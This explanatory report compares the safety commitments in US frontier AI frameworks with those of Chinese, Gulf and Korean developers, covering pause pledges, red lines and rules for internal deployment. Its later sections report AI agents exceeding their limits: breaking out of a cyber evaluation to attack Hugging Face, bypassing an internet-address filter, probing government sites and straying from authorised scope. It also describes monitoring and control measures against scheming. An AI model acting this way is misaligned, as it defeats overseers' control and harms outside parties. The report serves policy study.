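# Safety provisions found in US frontier AI frameworks and missing from non-Western ones

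## Which developers have published a framework, and what counts as missing

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer says how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and "severe" usually means harm on the scale of a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. Since 2023, most large US developers have published such a policy. Few developers in China, the Gulf states or South Korea have, and the policies they did publish lack some of the promises in the US ones. The gap looks wider or narrower depending on which documents one compares and what one counts as missing.

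### How a framework works

Most frameworks follow roughly the same procedure. The developer picks its threat models, which are plausible routes from a model's abilities to a catastrophe. For each route it sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. It tests its models against the thresholds before release, and often during training and after release as well. It tries to draw out everything a model can do, so that weak testing doesn't make a dangerous model look safe. When a model comes near a threshold, the developer limits what users can get out of it and guards the model weights more closely. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it and remove its safeguards. If these measures fall short, the developer withholds the model or stops working on it.

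OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a clear example. It set two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" when it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" when it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can complete the whole production cycle for a biological threat without a person, if connected to the right equipment. OpenAI promised not to release a High model until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it also promised safeguards during development, whether or not it planned a release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reprints the relevant clauses.

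METR introduced the idea of a frontier AI framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one in September of that year. METR compared three frameworks in August 2024 and twelve in December 2025. All of them began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large US developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it.

### What the Seoul signatories promised

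Much of the growth from three policies to twelve goes back to the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted in May 2024 and where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories named in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The UK Government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May and added further names on 7 February 2025, just before the next summit in Paris. Four companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty.

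According to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories promised to publish safety frameworks that measure the risks of their frontier models, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks. So a company like Zhipu has already promised, on paper, to withhold a model or even stop developing it. But it has not published a policy that states which risks it would consider too great, what tests it would use to judge them, and who in the company would decide.

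As of December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had none: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI from China, the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, Mistral from France and Inflection AI from the United States. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a different type of document. Nine of the eleven US signatories had published a framework, compared with two of the seven from China, the Gulf and South Korea, which is a large difference, though the numbers are small.

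Samsung's text is titled a safety framework, and counting it would bring the second figure to three. METR lists it separately from the twelve, which is reasonable because it concerns on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or an appliance instead of in a data centre. The device's memory and battery limit these models, keeping them far less capable than the most advanced systems. A policy for them does not cover what Samsung would do with a model that could help someone build a weapon.

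### The documents and their versions

The comparison covers nine US frameworks, including Google DeepMind's, because the company is based in London but has an American owner. The non-Western side consists of frameworks from G42 and Naver, a document from a state-backed Chinese laboratory, and, since December 2026, a policy from DeepSeek. The versions and risks below are those METR recorded in December 2025, except where the table gives another date. Loss of control means people lose the ability to direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

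| Developer | Document and version | Severe risks it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, 2.2 (3.0 by June 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, 3.0 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
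| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons; cyber; advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN weapons; cyber; automated AI research |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use; loss of control |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Cyber; CBRN; manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |
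| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Cyber; AI research; autonomous replication; biological weapons |
| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological; cyber |
| Naver (South Korea) | AI Safety Framework | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, 1.0 of July 2025 (2.0 by December 2026) | Cyber; biological and chemical; manipulation; uncontrolled AI research; deception and scheming; self-replication; collusion (version 1.0) |
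| DeepSeek (China) | AI Systemic Risk Management Policy, summary of 3 December 2026 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

The risks in the right-hand column do not divide neatly by region. Naver named loss of control when Meta and Amazon did not, and the longest list is Chinese. The US frameworks differ from the others more in what developers commit to do than in which risks they list.

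Two of the twelve companies are more useful as a check on the comparison than as members of either side. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has a framework that concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and says much less about catastrophe. According to METR, NVIDIA's framework has a somewhat similar emphasis, so US frameworks are not all the same kind of document. Mistral, the French signatory, has no framework, so the developers without one are not only Chinese, Korean or from the Gulf.

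The US texts also change quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine developers by a US nonprofit with evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached. METR's December 2025 list showed Meta's framework covering only cyber, chemical and biological risks, but half a year later the institute credited Meta with provisions on loss of control. The index also found that several US companies had weakened their pledges to pause. Any gap reported between two frameworks therefore needs a date, and a gap can close because the stronger framework was weakened.

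In December 2025, METR recorded revisions to the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but none to those of G42 or Naver. G42's framework resembles its US counterparts at least partly because G42 wrote it with METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. G42 adopted the same system of thresholds and graded safeguards.

### China: a laboratory's framework and a company's policy

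The Shanghai document is the most detailed Chinese counterpart to the US frameworks. It was written by staff at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and at Concordia AI, a safety and governance group with offices in Beijing and Singapore. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as intolerable thresholds, and that a model crossing a red line calls for suspending development, deployment or both. On paper, that is as strict as anything a US company has written. But the framework doesn't commit any commercial developer to follow it, and the companies that train China's most widely used models did not write it.

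Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025) that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although seventeen Chinese firms had signed a similar domestic pledge in December 2024. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek.

A document called a framework may not be a frontier safety framework. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* (September 2026) describes a safety framework at Tencent that covers data, algorithms and operations, and governance principles at Alibaba's Qwen such as reliability, privacy protection and human oversight. These are general rules for responsible products, and the description doesn't link any level of dangerous ability to a required response. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from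 China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, classifies risks for the whole economy and is not a developer's policy about its own models.

DeepSeek changed the picture on 3 December 2026, when it put a 12-page summary of its risk policy on its website. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three tiers for the company's unreleased models:

- L1 models are weaker, in the risk area concerned, than the strongest open-weight model, meaning the strongest one whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek may publish their weights once they pass the applicable safety assessment.
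- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the leading models that companies offer only through controlled channels. They need a red-line analysis, further safeguards and approval from a new ethics committee.
- L3 models match or beat those leading models. DeepSeek may publish their weights only if it finds, and records internally, a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines. The committee must approve these too.

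DeepSeek decides separately on its web and programming services. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek tests every model whose weights it plans to release without the guardrails that run on its own servers, because those guardrails are not included with the weights.

This is a frontier safety framework by the definition above, because the company tests for severe risks and ties consequences to the results. DeepSeek's tiers depend on where a model stands relative to its rivals, while OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can help a person do. The same model could therefore be L3 in one year and L1 in the next without having become any safer. The reasoning is that releasing a model adds little danger if the world can already download a better one. Meta, in the text that METR excerpted, also set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.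 Under both schemes, a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, can add up to a large increase in risk.

DeepSeek's policy is the first in this set of documents to tie a company to the Shanghai framework. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0. Referring to the categories is a weaker commitment than adopting them, and DeepSeek has published only a summary of the policy.

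That leaves Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute without a framework. The evidence for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud runs to June 2026. The evidence for the other three is METR's list of December 2025, so whether they still lacked one at the end of 2026 is less certain.

### Three kinds of absence

"Missing" can mean three things, and they do not carry the same weight as evidence.

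A developer may have no framework at all, as was true of Z.ai in June 2026. Every provision is then missing, which is little evidence of the company's attitude to any one of them. The absence of rules for internal use, for example, does not show that Z.ai considered such rules and decided against them.

A developer may have a framework that omits a provision. Naver's has no provision for securing model weights, whereas the other eleven frameworks in METR's comparison do. This is better evidence of a gap than the absence of a framework, because Naver wrote a policy and left the subject out, whether by choice or by oversight.

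Some provisions exist but are vague or apply only in narrow conditions. G42 sets thresholds for biological threats and cyberattacks but mentions autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions". A reader could reasonably mark autonomy as either present or absent. Cases like this probably explain much of the disagreement between published comparisons of frameworks.

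All three describe published documents, which may not match what developers do. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reported in September 2025, citing one unnamed person, that DeepSeek was already running internal evaluations for such risks, more than a year before it published a policy. Companies also sometimes publish promises they do not keep. But outsiders can hold a developer only to what it has made public, so an unpublished practice does little to make it accountable.

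### Five provisions and three explanations

Five provisions of the US frameworks are the ones to look for elsewhere:

- Commitments to withhold or pause come in two strengths: a non-deployment commitment is a promise not to release a model whose risks the developer cannot reduce enough, and a pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or training it until safeguards are adequate.
- Rules for internal deployment govern how the developer's own staff and systems use a model before, or without, its public release.
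- Criteria for misalignment and deception specify what would show that a model is pursuing unintended aims, or hiding them from its developers.
- Weight-security levels are graded standards of protection against theft of the weights, which rise with the model's capability.
- External review means that outsiders examine a model's risks, its safeguards, or whether the developer has followed its own framework.

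One of three possible explanations for any gaps is that developers outside the West see the risks differently. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". If that difference causes the gaps, they should mostly concern particular dangers, such as loss of control, and persist even after a company has written a framework.

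Regulatory substitution means that a provision is missing from company policy because state rules already impose it. CNA describes a Chinese system of developer obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, which makes this explanation plausible. If it is right, each missing provision should have a matching state rule. The US record fits the general argument poorly, though, because regulation there has pushed companies to write frameworks instead of making them unnecessary.

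The remaining explanation is that the policies are young, or that the companies have had less money and staff to write them or fewer dangerous capabilities to address. Elmgren and colleagues judged the Chinese safety field "far less mature" than the American one. If this explanation is right, the gaps should resemble those in early US frameworks and shrink as models improve. DeepSeek's policy appeared about three years after Anthropic's first, which fits reasonably well. But one company is weak evidence, and pressure from regulators would explain the timing nearly as well.

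## Commitments to pause development or withhold a model

When a company withholds a dangerous model, its staff can still use it, thieves can try to steal the weights, and its researchers can train it into something more capable. A non-deployment commitment covers only the harm that outside users might do. A pause commitment also covers what happens before release, but it puts the company at a much greater disadvantage, because its competitors keep training while it waits.

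The ideas of pausing development and withholding a model both date from the time of the first frameworks. The UK government's 2023 guidance *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance and to be prepared to pause development or deployment if the matching safeguards were not in place. METR found that, as of December 2025, nine of the twelve published frameworks included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development.

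Seven of the nine US frameworks included a promise to halt development, and seven included a promise to withhold a model. Amazon and xAI promised only to withhold a model, while Magic and NVIDIA promised only to halt development. Outside the US, the Abu Dhabi company G42 made both promises, going further than Amazon and xAI, while Naver, like them, promised only to withhold a model. These counts reveal little about the strength of the promises, because one full of exceptions counts the same as a strict one.

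### What the clauses require

The table gives the main clauses. Anthropic's comes from version 2.2 of its policy, a version the company has since replaced. Google's comes from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind and was published on 17 April.

| Developer | Withholding a model | Halting development |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2.2) | Withdraws a released model if it cannot put the required safeguards, or equivalent interim ones, in place | Pauses training of comparable or stronger models until weight security meets the required standard |
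| OpenAI (Preparedness Framework, 2) | Does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks | At Critical, halts until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |
| Google (3.1) | Releases a model only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk | Continues if it judges the security of the weights adequate |
| Meta | Does not release a model at its high threshold | Stops at its critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk |
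| Microsoft | Pauses deployment if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk | Pauses development on the same condition |
| Amazon | Does not deploy a model past a critical threshold without appropriate safeguards | No promise |
| G42 | Restricts deployment if it cannot reach the required deployment level | Pauses capability development if it cannot reach the required security level |
| Naver | Rules out deployment for some systems | No promise |

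Anthropic's old rule was the most detailed. It treated protection against misuse by users separately from protection of the weights against theft. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place at once, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those also failed, the company would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one. If the failure concerned the security of the weights, it would delete them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, notes that frameworks vary on this point, with some including deletion of the weights and others going no further than a pause.

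G42's rule uses the same division, with four levels of deployment safeguards and four of security. If the company cannot control users' access to a dangerous ability, it restricts deployment. If it cannot protect the weights, it stops developing the model's capabilities. The reasoning is that a model no outsider can use does little harm through misuse, but a model that can be stolen becomes more dangerous with every round of training. "Restricts" is weaker than "withholds", because a company can restrict a model by offering it to fewer customers. The pause clause leaves no such room, and it applies regardless of what other developers do.

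Google makes a similar division, but its rule is a test for acceptable risk rather than an instruction to stop. Before releasing a model that has reached one of Google's misuse thresholds, the company must judge that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and what other public models can already do. The test does not apply to internal use or further development.

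To release a model or continue training it, Google must also be satisfied with the security of the model's weights. Google can meet this requirement by reaching the security level it recommends, by finding that its security at least matches what other developers apply to similar models, or by deciding that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google could therefore miss its own recommended level and continue training if its competitors' security for similar models was no better. The policy does not specify what happens to a model that fails the test.

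OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the words "halt further development", which makes its rule look like the strictest of the US ones. But the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, and development can then continue under them. OpenAI itself writes the standard and decides whether it is good enough.

OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk sufficiently. The wording on development is less direct. OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use where the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that it would not approve one where the risk is too high. The explicit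 commitment to halt development is in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI describes as its own approach and which may go beyond what the law requires. The difference between the documents matters because California's SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes under that law, and OpenAI has named the *Frontier Governance Framework* as that document.

Meta promised to "stop development" of a model that reached its critical threshold, but only if it could not mitigate the risk. Because that threshold depends on what a model would uniquely enable, a model that only matched a dangerous rival might never reach it. Microsoft's commitment is the broadest because it covers any risk the company finds it cannot sufficiently mitigate. It is also the easiest to interpret generously, because Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient. Amazon's commitment covers only deployment,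 so the company could train a model past its threshold for cyberattacks, fail to find working safeguards, and keep training it without breaking its policy.

Commitments to pause development or withhold a model are often vague, wherever the developer is based. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined all twelve policies for SaferAI. They found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Even an outsider who knew every test result would often be unable to predict whether the company would stop.

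### Red lines in the Chinese texts

The Shanghai framework uses firmer language, requiring suspension when a model crosses a red line into the red zone. But Chen and colleagues word the rule as "suspension of development and/or deployment", which leaves open whether a developer must stop training or may just keep the model off the market. They placed every model they tested in the green or yellow zone, so nobody had yet had to decide which the rule requires.

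Version 2.0 may be looser. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion to it that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, describes the red zone as requiring "extraordinary measures such as development and deployment restrictions". A restriction can be much milder than a suspension, but the phrase could also be shorthand for the same rule, so it is weak evidence of a change.

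The companion matters more for Z.ai, which had published no framework as of June 2026. It deals with open-weight release, where a non-deployment rule is more important than it is for a company like Anthropic. Anthropic could withdraw a model from its own servers and replace it, but a developer cannot take back weights it has published. Tse and colleagues point out that anyone can undo a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples, and that input filters and identity checks do not come with the weights. They conclude that open-weight models need lower capability thresholds than models available only through a company's own service.

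Their release rule has three steps:

- In the green zone, a developer publishes the weights in full, provided the risk stays acceptable even for versions that others have deliberately altered.
- In the yellow zone, it releases the model in stages, gives access only to vetted researchers and auditors, or offers it through its own service while it evaluates whether to publish the weights.
- In the red zone, it suspends or postpones the release until it has evaluated the model again.

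If a model is found to belong in the red zone after release, others can only limit the damage. The rule against deploying red-zone models is clear, and it is stricter than Google's in one respect, because developers must judge a model by what an attacker could turn it into. It includes no matching instruction to stop training. It also does not bind Z.ai the way G42's framework binds G42, because Tse and colleagues offer it as a recommendation to developers in general. Z.ai's staff helped write it, which makes it awkward for the company to ignore, but Z.ai has not promised to follow it.

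DeepSeek's December 2026 policy binds the company itself. It requires a safety margin before DeepSeek publishes the weights of its strongest models. This is a non-deployment commitment, but it covers only the weights. The policy's tiers set no condition for training.

### One failed test, five companies

A company might train a model, find that it has passed the threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks, and then discover that testers can get round the safeguards meant to prevent this use.

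Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations only as a capability to investigate, with no fixed safeguards attached. Had they been a formal threshold, Anthropic would have had to find an equally strong interim measure or withhold the model. Under the current policy, version 3.0, the company no longer promises to pause development for lack of adequate safeguards when it has no significant lead over a competitor. It might still pause if it were well ahead. It would have to explain its reasoning in its Risk Reports, which now set out the dangers of its models.

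OpenAI's commitments depend on how dangerous the model is. A model reaches tier 2 of the company's legal framework, roughly the High level of its Preparedness Framework, if it removes the bottlenecks that keep small groups from scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must withhold such a model until better safeguards reduce the risk, but it can continue training it under appropriate security controls. A model reaches tier 3, or Critical, if it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must then also have safeguards for the development stage, and must halt development if it has not yet specified them.

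If a G42 model reaches the company's cyberattack threshold without the required deployment safeguards, G42 must restrict its deployment. Development can continue, because those safeguards address misuse by users. If testers showed that an intruder could copy the model's weights, G42 would also have to pause capability development. The company's Frontier AI Governance Board is responsible for overseeing compliance and investigating breaches.

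The example is hard to apply to Naver because METR did not find capability thresholds in Naver's framework. Naver would have to treat the attack risk as a form of misuse and decide whether the model is among the systems it should not deploy. If so, it must withhold the model, but it could continue training it.

MiniMax, a Chinese company that joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, has made only the general promise they contain, which is not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds. It had published no thresholds by December 2025, so outsiders could not tell whether it had broken this promise. Alibaba Cloud did not sign the commitments. Chinese regulators could order either company to suspend a service, but that is a state power, not part of either company's policy.

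OpenAI, G42 and Anthropic, the three companies whose frameworks tie consequences to how well safeguards perform, would probably withhold the model or limit its release. OpenAI would have to stop training it only in the most serious case, G42 only if the weights were at risk, and Anthropic only if it judged itself far enough ahead. A company can therefore have such a clause, comply with it fully, and still continue training the dangerous model.

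### The US retreat from pause pledges

Anthropic, which published the first framework, made the largest change. In December 2025, METR counted it among the developers with conditions for halting development. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, rebuilt the policy around the Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, covered the change under the title *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026).

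Because of the condition about a lead, the new rule requires the least of a company when a competitor is close behind, which is when the company is most tempted to cut corners. If two leading developers both adopted the rule and neither was clearly ahead, neither would have to pause.

Other US developers had already tied their promises to their competitors' behaviour. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, say publicly that it was adjusting, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google's clause on other public models has fewer conditions. Google reasons that releasing its own model is likely to add little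 risk if similar models are available with weak safeguards.

Developers make a serious argument that a company pausing alone would give up a lot and achieve little. Google writes that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. If one careful company stops while others continue, the dangerous ability still reaches the world, and the company loses its influence over how the technology develops. An attacker who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever model refuses least.

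Stelling and colleagues reply that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry gradually lower its standards without anyone deciding that it should, because each company can point to the others. They also found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision is sensible or simply weakens a commitment when a company publishes no log of its changes. Tse and colleagues also worry that risk could build up over successive releases, and they advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release.

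The argument from competitors is fairly persuasive for misuse but much less so for loss of control. With misuse, a second dangerous model may add little to the harm that the first already makes possible. But if a company's own model might evade its oversight, a rival running the same risk doesn't make that model any safer, and only adds a second model that might escape. A pause clause that lapses whenever a competitor is close therefore removes protection against loss of control, where the argument for lapsing is weakest.

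The law may have added to the pressure for weaker commitments. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A firm promise to halt training is easier to break than a promise to consider the options, and a breach is easier to prove. That would give lawyers a reason to prefer softer wording, but nobody has shown that it caused the changes of 2026.

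The US lead on this provision has narrowed because leading US developers have weakened their commitments. G42's unconditional pause clause, unrevised as of December 2025, is stricter on paper than Anthropic's current policy. One reason may be that G42 gives up little by promising to stop at thresholds its models are far from reaching, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have had to consider what they would soon lose by pausing.

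### OpenAI's Critical rule and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's Critical rule was tested on an actual model, GPT-6 Astra, in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, had broken out of a cyber evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026).

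On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, covering training aimed at deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, and on 3 September it began releasing the model to selected customers.

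OpenAI classified a model as Critical, its highest danger level, and started releasing it two days later. Its commitment to "halt further development" did not forbid the release of a Critical model. It required safeguards during development and a halt until OpenAI had specified them. The company could argue that its strengthened controls, which it had applied before the formal classification, met that requirement. Applying them early fits the practice, described in OpenAI's legal framework, of treating a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule out that the model has crossed it.

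OpenAI released Astra but withheld its full cyber capabilities from general users. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get them, and the general version refuses advanced cyber requests. The Shanghai framework calls for suspension when a model crosses a red line. OpenAI's Critical level is closer to the Shanghai yellow zone, where a developer may continue with stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, so comparing the two documents by the severity of their labels would be misleading.

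A further pause, in September, was not triggered by a capability threshold. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said that it would also pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026) linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites, and reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A few days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September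 2026) reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI's published rules did not call for a response on this scale. Under its incident response plan, teams investigate an incident and, if necessary, mitigate and contain it, but the plan's public description does not mention pausing training. The thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas the trigger in September was something an agent had done. OpenAI stopped more than its policy required, which counts against the cynical view that companies do only the minimum they have written down.

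Pauses like these are hard to rely on. OpenAI decided what to stop, when to stop and when it felt confident enough to resume, and in August it exempted some of its training. Outsiders could not have predicted the September pause from the company's policy, or used that policy to object if it had carried on.

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 is a Chinese parallel, though the company delayed a release rather than pausing development. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported the staged release on 10 September 2026, two months before Z.ai put its name to the open-weight framework. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited the model's potential for both useful and harmful purposes and first let vetted security partners test it in controlled settings. It then broadened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The account comes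 partly from Z.ai's own staff, and the company gave up much less than OpenAI did when it stopped training. Still, Z.ai delayed a release because of risk without having a published rule, so the lack of a clause is poor evidence that a company would never hold a model back.

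## Rules for models used inside the company

Developers usually deploy a model internally before they release it. A staged release like Z.ai's delays public access but doesn't limit what the developer's staff do with the model in the meantime.

### How an unreleased model can do harm

Model weights can be stolen before a release because they are on the developer's computers from the start of training. Google also treats weight security as protection against a model that tries to copy itself to outside computers.

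Even if nothing is stolen, agents used inside an AI company can do damage, because they may work on code and training systems that customers never touch. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, says that agents a developer relies on heavily could interfere with the training of their successors, or with the evidence the company uses to judge whether those successors are safe. The Future of Life Institute points out that internal use is usually the first time a highly capable model works for long stretches in contact with the outside world, so the developer has little experience of how it will behave.

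A model that is good at AI research can speed up the creation of more dangerous models. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power behind a model triples and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. The company would then have to test and safeguard two years' worth of new abilities in one year, even if no customer ever used the models that sped up the research.

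### What the US developers require

US rules for internal use differ in what triggers them and what the developer must then do. The Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta entries are based on texts in force by July 2026, and the Microsoft and G42 entries on what METR recorded in December 2025.

| Developer | Internal use that the rule covers | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Google | High-risk uses of a model at its AI-research thresholds | Complete a safety case and have an internal body accept it first |
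| OpenAI | Large-scale use of a model rated High in cybersecurity | Put safeguards against misalignment in place |
| Anthropic | Models that pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones | Publish an analysis within 30 days of determining this |
| Meta | Internal use of frontier models in general | Assess the risks regularly and report to authorities as appropriate |
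| Microsoft | No separate trigger for internal use; any risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Pause development |
| G42 | Possession of the weights of a dangerous model | Meet the required security level |

Google's rule is the clearest example of a check before internal use. Google has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the lower one when Google has used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher one when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google must then write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The evidence can include tests of the safeguards, the model's tendency to misbehave and the record of earlier incidents. An internal body must accept the case before Google releases the model or puts it to a "high-risk"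 internal use. Google defines these as employee uses that could enable a severe threat, such as automating AI research or building internal security infrastructure.

Google also reviews high-risk internal uses of models that fall below these thresholds but could evade basic oversight. It requires no safety case for them, but it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable.

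This check, like Google's test for misuse, does not apply to further development, so Google can continue training a model whose safety case has failed. The misuse test also exempts internal use, because Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough, for now, to stop its own employees from misusing a model.

Google promises to fully assess a new model's dangerous abilities before its first external release, but sets no such deadline for internal use. The lower AI-research threshold depends on what Google has already achieved with the model, so a model can reach it only after a period of internal use. By then, Google can use a safety case only to decide whether to continue that use. But Google sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical ones, which could give it some warning.

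OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers significant agents that the company deploys only internally. The most specific rule, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, applies when a model reaches High in cybersecurity. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The framework gives examples of such safeguards:

- A second AI system watches what agents do and looks for harmful actions or scheming.
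- The system requires a person to approve agents' actions, either by default or when the monitor raises a concern.
- People can read an honest account of the model's reasoning.
- The company logs every action in a database that nobody can edit, and reviews the log for signs of harm.

OpenAI chose a cybersecurity threshold for a rule about misalignment because a model would need hacking skills to escape or sabotage research. It told the institute that high cyber ability removes a bottleneck to such attempts, especially when the model can also work independently for long periods.

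OpenAI's rule applies based on the scale of internal use, while Google's applies based on its purpose. A few agents rewriting the company's security software would be a high-risk use at Google, but might not count as large-scale use at OpenAI. If thousands of employees used a model rated High for routine programming, OpenAI's rule would probably apply, but Google's might not.

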